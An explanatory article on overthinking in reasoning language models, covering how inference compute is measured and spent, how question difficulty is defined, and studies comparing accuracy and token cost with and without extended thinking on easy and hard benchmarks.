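# Overthinking in language models: why extra inference compute does not reliably improve answers to simple queries

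## What inference compute is and how it is spent

A large language model is a program that continues text. Inference compute is the computation it uses to answer questions after it has been trained. A user or a company can increase this computation by letting the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, having it answer the same question many times, or using a bigger model. The extra computation often improves answers to hard problems but usually helps little on easy ones, where a model that already had the right answer sometimes reasons its way to a wrong one. Researchers call this excess overthinking. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the subject, describes it as a tendency to produce reasoning that is longer or more complicated than the task needs, which adds delay and expense and occasionally reduces accuracy.

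### Tokens and what they cost

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides answering into two stages. First, the model processes all the question's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each. Then it writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end.

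Most of the arithmetic in each run involves the model's parameters, the numbers that training set. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Since a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, a model with N parameters spends about 2N FLOPs on every token, and an answer that involves T tokens, question and output together, costs about

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × T

Many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token, in which case N counts the active ones.

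If a model with 50 billion parameters answers a 25-token question in 36 tokens, it processes 61 tokens in total. This takes 2 × 50 billion × 61, or about 6.1 trillion FLOPs. If it first writes 312 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to 373 tokens and the compute to about 37 trillion FLOPs, six times as much.

Thinking tokens are the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. They made up 312 of the 348 output tokens in a sample usage record from *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models. OpenAI hides these tokens from its customers but bills for them as output, and its developer guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands per problem.

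The simple formula leaves out attention, the operation through which each new token draws on all the tokens before it, and which takes more compute as the text gets longer. *AgentTTS* (2025), a paper on dividing a compute budget among the parts of a complex task, estimates that each token takes about 2N + 4LDt FLOPs, where L is the number of layers in the model, D is the width of each layer and t is the number of tokens already in the text. For a conventional 50-billion-parameter model with 64 layers of width 8,192, attention adds about a fifth to the compute for the 10,000th token, and shortly before the 50,000th token it takes as much compute as everything else combined. The simple formula is therefore close for short answers but too low for very long chains of reasoning.

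FLOPs also predict waiting time poorly. Epoch AI estimates that while a model writes, its chips spend more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The model also has to generate tokens one at a time. A thousand tokens of thinking therefore add much more waiting time than a thousand extra tokens in the question.

### Three ways to spend more

More thinking tokens in one chain raise T within a single attempt. Because the steps are sequential, the model can use later ones to build on, check or discard earlier ones.

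Parallel sampling raises T by having the model answer the same question several times. The answers can differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The final answer is chosen either by majority vote, which takes the most common answer, or by a verifier, a program or model that scores each candidate. The attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits little longer than for one, and the model can process the question once for all of them.

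A larger model raises N. Every token costs more, though there may be no more of them.

For the question above, the sums look like this, leaving out attention and the cost of choosing among samples:

| Method | Tokens processed | FLOPs (trillions) | Multiple of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, 50 billion parameters | 61 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 312 thinking tokens, then the answer | 373 | 37 | 6 |
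| 10,000 thinking tokens, then the answer | 10,061 | 1,006 | 165 |
| 16 direct answers in parallel | 601 | 60 | 10 |
| Direct answer, 700 billion parameters | 61 | 85 | 14 |

The methods can be compared by measuring their compute in a common unit. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to compare a small model given extra computation with a model about 14 times its size. Providers now sell several of these options together. OpenAI, for example, offers models at different prices, each with effort settings that adjust how much the model thinks. Some services add a router, which picks the model before it starts answering.

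Generating a single long chain of reasoning became the usual way to use inference compute after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. That model popularised reasoning models, which Raschka (2026) defines in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* as models that output an intermediate trace working through the task step by step. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training. The model attempted problems in mathematics and programming, and a program checked the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Nobody graded the reasoning in between, but the model still learned to write out explanations, backtrack and correct itself. This kind of reward does not depend on length, so a right answer after 5,000 tokens earns as much as one after 50.

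Longer reasoning does help on hard problems. Even *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026), which is about the harm thinking can do, first describes its gains in mathematics, programming and problems that combine text with images. The likely reason for these gains is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation on each token. A problem with many dependent steps may not fit within that limit, but the model can spread the work over a thousand tokens, writing down intermediate results along the way. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reasoning models seem to improve by working over longer text, and not by computing more deeply per token than the models they were built from.

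Snell and colleagues expected extra inference compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty is in drawing conclusions from it. Thinking longer will not give a model a date of birth it never learned.

### Easy for whom

A question is easy for a given model if the model answers it correctly nearly every time with little or no thinking. The same question can therefore be easy for one model and hard for another. Much research instead uses difficulty labels that do not depend on a model, such as the question's intended school grade, an expert's rating, or the number of steps in a worked solution. These labels take little effort to obtain and are available before anyone runs a model on the question.

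A more direct way to measure a question's difficulty is to count how often the model answers it correctly. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 answers to each question from their model, computed the share that were right, and sorted the questions into five groups by that share. The groups were better than the questions' original difficulty labels at predicting where extra computation would help. But this method needs an answer key, which nobody has for a new question from a user, and 2,048 attempts, which use far more computation than any thinking they could save. A verifier's scores can replace the answer key, but the method still needs the attempts, and Snell and colleagues did not count the computation these use.

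Another approach pools many models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each model j an ability θ and each question i a difficulty b, and fits both to the record of right and wrong answers so that

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 97% chance when its ability exceeds the difficulty by 3.5. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer this measure of difficulty to a plain failure rate because it accounts for which models failed, and a question that only weak models miss is not a hard one. This simplest version of the theory is limited for present purposes because it ranks questions in the same order for every model, so it cannot represent a question that is easy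 for one model and hard for another of equal ability.

Caldarella and colleagues instead measure the length of the shortest stretch of a model's reasoning after which it can give the right answer. This length is zero for a question that needs no reasoning.

These measures can disagree badly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied item response theory to the answers of thousands of models and split each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty. One third-grade question in a set of school science questions asks what happens to a ball rolling along the ground when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The question is among the easiest in the set by grade and takes about one step of reasoning, but it was in the hardest of the ten groups, and two large models of the time, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, got it wrong.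 Both models correctly answered an eighth-grade question on the drawbacks of dams, which was in the easiest group.

The number of steps also does not reliably indicate how difficult a problem is for models. Kordi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH figure may be lower partly because the sample included only problems from the top difficulty level, so their difficulty varied little.

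Newer models have similar blind spots. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The model recommended walking in all 20 trials, even though the car has to be at the car wash. When the prompt made the model state the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. How easy a question is therefore depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model.

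Human difficulty labels are still useful. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained simple linear readouts on the internal activity of 60 models. The best readout recovered the order in which people find competition problems difficult with a rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for an order based on models' success. The two orders covered different sets of problems, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model seems to carry a usable signal of how hard people would find a problem, which is different from how likely the model itself is to fail.

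### Two kinds of overthinking, and a ceiling

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 6. It reaches 102 in its second line, repeats the calculation twice and answers 102. This is wasteful overthinking, because the extra tokens cost money and don't change the answer. If the model makes a mistake while checking and answers 112, that is harmful overthinking. The opposite fault, underthinking, is stopping early on a question that more thinking would have solved.

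Caldarella and colleagues test whether overthinking is wasteful, which they call "verbose", or harmful. They cut a chain of reasoning after each step and force the model to answer at once. If some cut yields the right answer before the chain ends, they count everything after the first such cut as overthinking. It is wasteful if the final answer is still right and harmful if the final answer is wrong. However, an early right answer may be luck. A blind guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and a long chain offers many places to cut, so some of the right answers that a model appears to lose may have been guesses. This is less of a concern when the model has to write its own answer.

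The case against heavy thinking on easy questions does not depend on harm, however. A model that is right 97% of the time can gain at most three points, however much it thinks. Let p be its accuracy with little thinking, r the share of its wrong answers that more thinking repairs, and d the share of its right answers that more thinking spoils. Then

new accuracy = p + (1 − p) × r − p × d

When p is 97%, extra thinking that corrects half of all errors adds 1.5 points, but turning fewer than 2% of the right answers wrong cancels that gain. When p is 40%, correcting half of the errors adds 30 points, and three quarters of the right answers would have to turn wrong to cancel it.

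The number of tokens used per additional correct answer also differs. At 312 thinking tokens a question, a thousand questions take 312,000 tokens. If thinking corrected every error and introduced none, the model at 97% accuracy would use 10,400 tokens for each additional correct answer, and the model at 40% would use 520.

In practice the ceiling is often lower because benchmarks contain mistakes. Kordi and colleagues found five wrong answer keys among the hardest tenth of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. A model that answers those five correctly loses almost 0.4 percentage points, and more thinking can't recover them unless it leads the model to the same wrong answers as the key.

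The benefit of majority voting also depends on how the model's 97% accuracy is spread across questions. If the model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three attempts raises accuracy to about 99.7%, nearly all of the available gain, for three times the output. Voting gains nothing if the model always gets the same 3% of questions wrong in the same way, and only a different line of reasoning or a different model could help.

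This argument limits how much accuracy can improve, but it does not address how much the improvement is worth. For a service that answers a million questions a day, a gain of three percentage points means 30,000 more correct answers a day, which may justify a good deal of computation if a single error is expensive.

The ceiling also does not carry over to a mixed set of questions. Sun and colleagues stress that a benchmark score is an average over the difficulty levels in the benchmark, and the measured benefit of thinking is the same kind of average. If thinking adds one point on easy questions and 30 on hard ones, it will raise the score by about four points on a test that is 90% easy questions, and by more than 15 on an evenly split test.

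## Asking reasoning models for 2 + 3

Research on overthinking began with simple arithmetic. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave easy problems to early reasoning models and found that the models solved each one repeatedly. The group, from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released the paper in December 2024, three months after o1, and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, credit the paper with naming overthinking.

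The study mainly tested QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and a preview version of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced both, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has an adjustable effort setting (*Exstill*, 2026). The token counts therefore describe only the first generation of reasoning models.

### Thirteen solutions to one sum

Chen and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3, and it wrote 901 tokens. The answer appeared after 39. The model then broke the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, did some algebra, converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic might change the result. Chen and colleagues count any part of the output that contains an explicit answer as a solution, so the response has 13 solutions, all giving 5.

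The DeepSeek preview used 936 tokens to answer 2 + 3. It added apples, then fingers, moved along a number line, and later checked that two oranges and three bananas make five fruits. On average, the reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as conventional models did (1,953% more).

Chen and colleagues proposed two measures of this waste. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens that the model has written by the time it first reaches the right answer, averaged over a set of n questions:

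outcome efficiency = (1/n) × Σ σᵢ × (Fᵢ / Tᵢ)

Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the response to question i, and Fᵢ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. σᵢ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3, outcome efficiency is 39 / 901, or 4.3%.

A response with no right answer scores zero, so the measure reflects both accuracy and efficiency. If a model gives exactly one solution per question, the measure equals accuracy. It does not detect harmful overthinking, because a response still gets credit if it includes the right answer but later replaces it with a wrong one.

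Process efficiency allows for the possibility that a second solution is worth having if it approaches the problem differently. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, group the solutions to each question by approach. Only the first solution in each group counts:

process efficiency = (1/n) × Σ (Dᵢ / Tᵢ)

Dᵢ is the number of tokens in solutions that take a new approach, whether or not they are correct. GPT-4o found seven approaches among the 13 solutions to 2 plus 3. The first solutions to use each approach contain 39 + 109 + 39 + 29 + 29 + 19 + 59 = 323 tokens, so process efficiency is 323 / 901, or 35.8%. This standard is generous because it counts converting 2 and 3 into another number system as useful work.

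### Easier problems, more repetition

The researchers then ran the models on three sets of mathematics problems. ASDIV has 2,305 elementary-school word problems, GSM8K has somewhat harder ones, and MATH500 has 500 competition problems taken from MATH, at five levels of difficulty. The DeepSeek preview was available only through a website that allowed 50 messages a day, so they tested it only on MATH500.

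In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. The conference slides by Chen and colleagues put the figure at more than 85%. By either figure, most of the later solutions had no error to fix. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, 38.7% of the response. QwQ's outcome efficiency was 41.8% on ASDIV and 50.4% on GSM8K.

Later solutions also added few new ideas. In the second, the model often double-checked the first by the same method. The third was more likely to use a different method, but on most of the test sets, fewer than 30% of fourth solutions took a new approach.

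This repetition was more common on easy problems. On the two easiest levels of MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.75 solutions per problem and the DeepSeek preview averaged 3.35. On the two hardest levels, they averaged 3.0 and 2.7. Total tokens still rose with difficulty because each solution to a hard problem is longer. Someone looking only at token counts would therefore think the models were adjusting their effort sensibly.

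The trend is weaker across the three test sets. QwQ averaged 3.6 solutions on ASDIV, 3.2 on GSM8K and 3.3 on MATH500. The slides instead use solutions per 1,000 tokens, which makes the contrast look larger, with about 5 on ASDIV and 1.4 on MATH500. But this rate would fall on harder problems even if the model always gave the same number of solutions.

A later study, *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in six of eight reasoning models. While thinking, those six stated more answers per response on MATH500 than on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder contest. R1-0528, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 6.3 answers on MATH500 and 3.7 on AIME. The exceptions were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which averaged about three on both, and a small model trained on R1's outputs, which stated fewer answers on MATH500.

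Other measurements on models released after QwQ-32B-Preview also find large amounts of unneeded reasoning, though they define it differently:

- *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts tokens written after a model's trial answer first matches its final one, whether or not that answer is right. These made up 41–52% of reasoning tokens across five models.
- *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimates that 41–74% of thinking tokens in six open models came after the point where the model needed them.
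- Zhai and colleagues took correct responses from four models, cut the reasoning short and forced an answer. On average they could remove 61–93% of the steps from the end and still get the right answer. When they gave the shortened reasoning to an outside model, GPT-4o mini, the figure was 31–60%.

The figures from Zhai and colleagues are high partly because a model forced to answer early can be right before it has written any answer down. In six of their eight combinations of model and test set, the first step of reasoning was enough for at least half of the correct responses. A model that can answer correctly after one step may not have needed the reasoning at all.

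### What one more right answer costs

The results also allow a rough price for accuracy, in extra tokens for each additional right answer:

cost = (tokens with thinking − tokens without) / (accuracy with thinking − accuracy without)

In a revised version of the paper, which tested the full DeepSeek-R1, the conventional model Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.6% of ASDIV questions correctly, using 166 tokens per question. R1 answered 97.1% correctly, using 845. Per 100 questions, R1 wrote 67,900 more tokens and got 1.5 more answers right, which is about 45,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer. R1 wrote far more on the harder problems of MATH500, but its accuracy gain over Llama was also far larger, so each additional right answer took about 10,000 extra tokens.

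Replacing R1 with QwQ-32B-Preview gives the same ordering:

| Test set | Llama-3.3-70B: accuracy, tokens | QwQ-32B-Preview: accuracy, tokens | Extra tokens per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 95.6%, 167 | 96.2%, 715 | 91,000 |
| GSM8K | 92.6%, 235 | 94.3%, 746 | 30,000 |
| MATH500 | 75.4%, 575 | 92.8%, 2,409 | 10,500 |

The figures for easy questions are unstable because they are calculated by dividing by a very small gain in accuracy. On ASDIV, QwQ's lead of 0.6 points is about 14 questions out of 2,305. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues report that QwQ scored 96.9% on the same set with 742 tokens, which would reduce the extra tokens per additional correct answer from 91,000 to about 44,000. The choice of conventional model matters even more. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which specialises in mathematics, scored 96.3% on ASDIV with 210 tokens and 95.8% on GSM8K with 312. It beat QwQ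 on both sets, so QwQ's extra tokens produced no additional correct answers.

Llama and R1 also differ in size and training, so longer thinking may not account for all of the gain. R1 needs less compute per token, because it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 70 billion. By the formula 2 × N × T, R1's output on an ASDIV question takes about 63 trillion FLOPs and Llama's about 23 trillion, so R1 uses 2.7 times the compute for five times the tokens. Comparing a single model with thinking on and off avoids both problems.

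### Training the model to stop sooner

Chen and colleagues also tried to train QwQ to stop repeating itself, using only the model's own responses. They had it answer each problem in a training set ten times and discarded the wrong answers. The shortest correct response to a problem averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259, so the model could often solve a problem with less than half the tokens it sometimes used.

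Fine-tuning QwQ to imitate the shortest responses cut tokens on MATH500 by only 2%. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one, worked better. With the shortest response preferred and the longest rejected, the best variant cut tokens by 22%.

The shortest responses still contained repeated solutions, so the researchers cut them down further. One version ended the preferred example at the first right solution. Another kept one more solution that reached the right answer, so that the model would not lose the habit of checking. The results on MATH500 were:

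| Preferred example in training | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| None (original QwQ) | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest right response | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| First right solution only | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| First right solution and one check | 92.8% | 1,331 |

The researchers chose the version with one check. They report that it cut token use on MATH500 by 48.6%, but their results show a cut of 44.7%. The higher figure matches the reduction on ASDIV, where tokens fell from 742 to 382 and accuracy went from 96.9% to 96.8%. On GSM8K, the trained model used 46% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 94.8% to 96.0%.

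Accuracy fell slightly on harder tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 59.6% to 59.1%, with 35% fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, it fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, with 46% fewer tokens. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem, which is too few to tell whether the training hurts performance on hard mathematics. Later methods pursue the same goal by penalizing length in the training reward.

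### Are the repeated solutions useful checks?

One objection is that the later solutions are checks. Outcome efficiency treats everything after the first right answer as waste, but it relies on an answer key that the model does not have. Process efficiency has a similar weakness, since repeating a calculation by the same method can catch a slip without adding a new idea. The training results give the objection some support, because the version of QwQ without a check scored 1.8 points lower on MATH500 than the version with one. That difference is only nine questions out of 500 and could be chance.

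Kang and colleagues tested the objection on a larger scale. They collected 3,427 responses from each of their eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, used another model to find every answer stated during the reasoning, and compared each answer with the previous one. In over 90% of cases, the model either kept a right answer or repeated a wrong one. For most models, a wrong answer became right in less than 2% of cases. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also looked at checks of intermediate steps, and found that about 85–95% of the checks by the small model Qwen3-8B confirmed the earlier work.

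These percentages alone do not show how well checking works, because a model that is usually right will make few corrections however good its checks are. The share of wrong first answers that get fixed is more informative. On MATH500, R1-0528's first answer was right 95.2% of the time and its final answer 98.4%, so its error rate fell by two thirds, from 4.8% to 1.6%. On AIME 2025, its accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, which removed about 3% of the errors. Checking was much more effective on MATH500, the easier set, probably because more of the errors there are slips that a second look can catch.

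R1-0528 still generated 2,194 tokens per MATH500 question after its first answer, almost as many as the 2,241 it needed to reach that answer. The extra tokens raised accuracy by 3.2 points, which is about 69,000 tokens per additional right answer. This time, both accuracies come from the same model.

The gain may also be overstated. Human reviewers rejected about 6% of a sample of the extracted answers, and an extraction error can make a correct first answer look wrong. Kang and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using a small detector model to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it stated an answer. On MATH500, this cut token use by 49% and lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4%. That three-point loss is smaller than the 5.2 points estimated from the extracted answers, but it still more than doubles the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

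The objection is partly right, because the later solutions do fix some mistakes. But they do little for a question like 2 plus 3, where the model is almost never wrong the first time. Checking can also lower accuracy. On AMC, another mathematics contest, R1-0528's accuracy fell from 96.4% at the first answer to 95.8% at the end.

Repeated solutions may also be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on correct responses cut off at different points, from the first stated answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of training text the same. The models trained on responses with six answers scored about four points higher than those trained on responses with one. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. The same models also wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens per response after their first answer.

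## Turning thinking on and off in the same model

Hybrid models have a switch that turns thinking on or off. Comparing the two modes avoids the differences in size and training that complicate the comparison between R1 and Llama, because both modes use the same parameters and the same stored knowledge.

Much of this research uses Qwen3, a family of hybrid models from Alibaba. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models switch between modes. With thinking on, the model writes an opening marker, its reasoning, a closing marker and then the answer. With thinking off, the software that formats the prompt adds an empty, already closed reasoning block, and the model continues from there.

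### What the switch does not hold fixed

A model can still reason in its visible answer when its thinking block is empty. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) compared Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, to the older conventional model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On MATH500, Qwen3 averaged 958 tokens per answer and the older model 703. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared 646 times in Qwen3's answers and never in the older model's. Another model, used as a judge, found reasoning in 92–100% of the answers that three sizes of Qwen3 wrote with thinking off. Some of this is ordinary working, since the paper's example prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Still, comparing answers with thinking on and off means comparing a lot of reasoning with a little, which probably understates how much reasoning helps.

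A hybrid model with thinking turned off also behaves differently from a model trained only on direct answers. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a base model on direct answers only, and a hybrid copy on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. With thinking off, the hybrid copy scored 77% on MATH500 using 2,971 tokens per answer, while the direct-answer copy scored 53% using 430.

Training a model with thinking off can make that mode more like its thinking mode. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and its internal activity shifted towards the pattern of its thinking mode. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off setting in current hybrids as an unstable halfway mode. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found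 that they had the most trouble answering without thinking in science and mathematics, where their accuracy was highest.

### Qwen3 at eight sizes

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested eight Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. The easiest reasoning tasks were first-grade word problems from ASDIV, date arithmetic (which month comes 10 years and 1 month after February 1068?) and simple logic grid puzzles. Harder sets included GSM8K. The table gives accuracy with thinking off, then on.

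| Parameters | ASDIV, grade 1 | Date arithmetic | Logic puzzles | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 87.7% → 97.4% | 5.0% → 35.4% | 26.7% → 75.0% | 50.8% → 74.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 94.9% → 99.5% | 56.3% → 85.8% | 61.7% → 96.3% | 65.3% → 87.0% |
| 4 billion | 99.5% → 100% | 91.7% → 97.1% | 91.3% → 100% | 76.0% → 91.8% |
| 8 billion | 97.4% → 99.0% | 86.4% → 90.0% | 89.2% → 99.6% | 80.0% → 92.0% |
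| 14 billion | 96.9% → 98.5% | 92.6% → 94.4% | 93.8% → 99.6% | 74.3% → 93.5% |
| 30 billion (3 active) | 98.0% → 99.0% | 98.5% → 98.8% | 88.8% → 99.6% | 79.5% → 94.0% |
| 32 billion | 94.9% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 99.6% | 65.3% → 92.3% |
| 235 billion (22 active) | 97.4% → 100% | 95.9% → 99.4% | 96.3% → 100% | 74.8% → 91.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that on simple reasoning tasks, thinking helps most in models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters and does little above that size. The clearest case is date arithmetic, where thinking raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score by almost 30 points, while the 32-billion-parameter model answered every question correctly in both modes. The larger model averaged 63 words per response with thinking off and 1,004 with it on.

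The difficulty of a date question depends on the model's size. In date arithmetic, thinking added roughly 2,500 words for each additional right answer from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and roughly 48,000 from the 14-billion-parameter model. Even for the small model, though, moving up a size used compute better than thinking did. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 91.7% without thinking, using 68 words, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% with thinking, using 805. By the formula 2 × N × T, the larger model's output took about a fifth of the compute.

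The threshold of 4 to 8 billion parameters does not hold for every task in the table. On logic puzzles, thinking added 4 to 12 points for models with at least 4 billion parameters, and on GSM8K it added 12 to 27. The benefit also grew with the school grade of the problem. For the largest model, thinking added less than 3 points on first-grade ASDIV problems but 14 on fifth-grade ones. The size at which thinking stops being useful seems to rise with the difficulty of the question.

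The GSM8K gains may overstate the benefit of thinking, because the scores with thinking off are surprisingly low. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 65%, while Llama-3.3-70B got 92.6% in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The token limit, which was 2,000 with thinking off and at least 8,000 with it on, is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the GSM8K answers without thinking averaged about 118 words. The models may have shown less working than conventional models usually do.

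Thinking was less useful for reading tasks. On SQuAD 2.0, where half of the sampled questions had no answer in the passage, turning thinking on lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 74.8% to 70.2%. The model's accuracy at finding a fact planted in a long text barely changed.

### How the models repeat themselves

To see what the extra words were for, Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split each chain of reasoning into "sub-thoughts". Each sub-thought had to make sense on its own, complete a logical step and state an answer. Gemini then labelled each one according to whether it verified or corrected the previous sub-thought, returned to an earlier one, tried another method or went off topic.

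One GSM8K problem asks how much of a doctor's nine-hour day remains after nine 20-minute patient visits and ten 30-minute appointments. The largest Qwen3 model found the answer, one hour, in its first sub-thought. It then repeated the calculation, considered whether the doctor takes breaks, and checked the conversion from minutes to hours. All four sub-thoughts gave the same answer.

The researchers turned each chain into a graph, with a point for each distinct answer and arrows for the moves between them, and combined the graphs of similar questions. Two patterns were common when a model considered three or more answers. In the "Explorer" pattern, typical of the largest Qwen3, any of the answers might be the right one, and the model often moved on after finding it. In "Late Landing", typical of the 30- and 32-billion-parameter models, the model usually went through wrong answers before reaching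 the right one last, but then verified it repeatedly.

The patterns require different stopping rules. On harder date questions, such as finding the date 3,674 days after 26 February 1068, the researchers stopped each model after it had verified an answer twice in a row. The largest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 53% to 62% with half the words, which is evidence of harmful overthinking. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 84% to 69%, but it recovered to 80% when the researchers allowed it three verifications, with about 40% fewer words than unrestricted thinking.

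The gain from stopping early suggests that overthinking was part of the cause of the largest model's low scores on these questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the scores to a limit on what the model can represent, beyond which more thinking is useless, but the smaller 8-billion-parameter model scored 82% on the same questions with thinking on.

### OptimalThinkingBench

A model that never thinks can score well on a test made only of easy questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines easy and hard questions to measure both overthinking and underthinking.

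The easy half has 1,327 general questions from 72 fields and 133 problems from the two lowest levels of MATH. One general question asks for the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model without a thinking mode, wrote the general questions and then answered each one eight times. The researchers kept a question only if all eight answers matched the expected one. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also leaves only general questions that a model has already answered reliably without thinking, which partly explains why thinking helps so little on this half.

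The hard half consists of tasks on which a small model with thinking, Qwen3-1.7B, outscored a large model without it, Qwen3-235B, by a set margin. These tasks are 11 kinds of puzzle, with 50 questions each, and 60 problems from two mathematics competitions.

On the easy half, a right answer loses value in proportion to the thinking tokens it uses, and is worth nothing from 1,000 tokens upwards. The benchmark defines this score as an area under a curve, which reduces to

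easy score = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × max(0, 1 − kᵢ/1000)

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 otherwise, and kᵢ is its number of thinking tokens. The hard score H is plain accuracy. The combined score is the harmonic mean of H and the easy score E:

combined score = 2 × E × H / (E + H)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a model has to do well on both halves. These are some of the results from the 33 models tested:

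| Model | Accuracy, easy half | Thinking tokens, easy half | Easy score | Accuracy, hard half | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 96.9% | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |
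| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 98.3% | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best combined score, followed by gpt-oss-120b, also from OpenAI. Both models thought briefly on easy questions and still did well on hard ones. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

Thinking did not make the models in the table worse on easy questions. For Claude Sonnet 4, it cut the error rate from 2.6% to 0.7%. The drawback was the number of tokens it used. Qwen3-235B used about 117,000 thinking tokens for each additional right answer on the easy half, compared with about 29,000 extra output tokens on the hard half. The scoring also favours the off mode, because it counts only tokens inside the thinking block and leaves out reasoning in the visible answer.

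Aggarwal and colleagues then tested five published methods for shortening reasoning, in six combinations of method and model. All six cut token use on easy questions, by 12% to 91%, but accuracy on the hard half fell in five. The largest loss came from L1, which trains a model to control the length of its reasoning. It cut Qwen3-8B's tokens on hard questions by 65%, and accuracy dropped from 47.7% to 34.6%. The exception was AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose when to think. It cut tokens by 82% on easy questions but only 13% on hard ones, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Reducing overthinking therefore doesn't have to cause underthinking, but most of these methods also shortened the reasoning that hard problems needed.

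Averaged over the Qwen3 models, a simple instruction not to overthink cut tokens on easy questions by 23% without changing accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on the hard half. "Let's think step by step", a common prompt phrase, made the models write 10% more on easy questions and did not make them more accurate.

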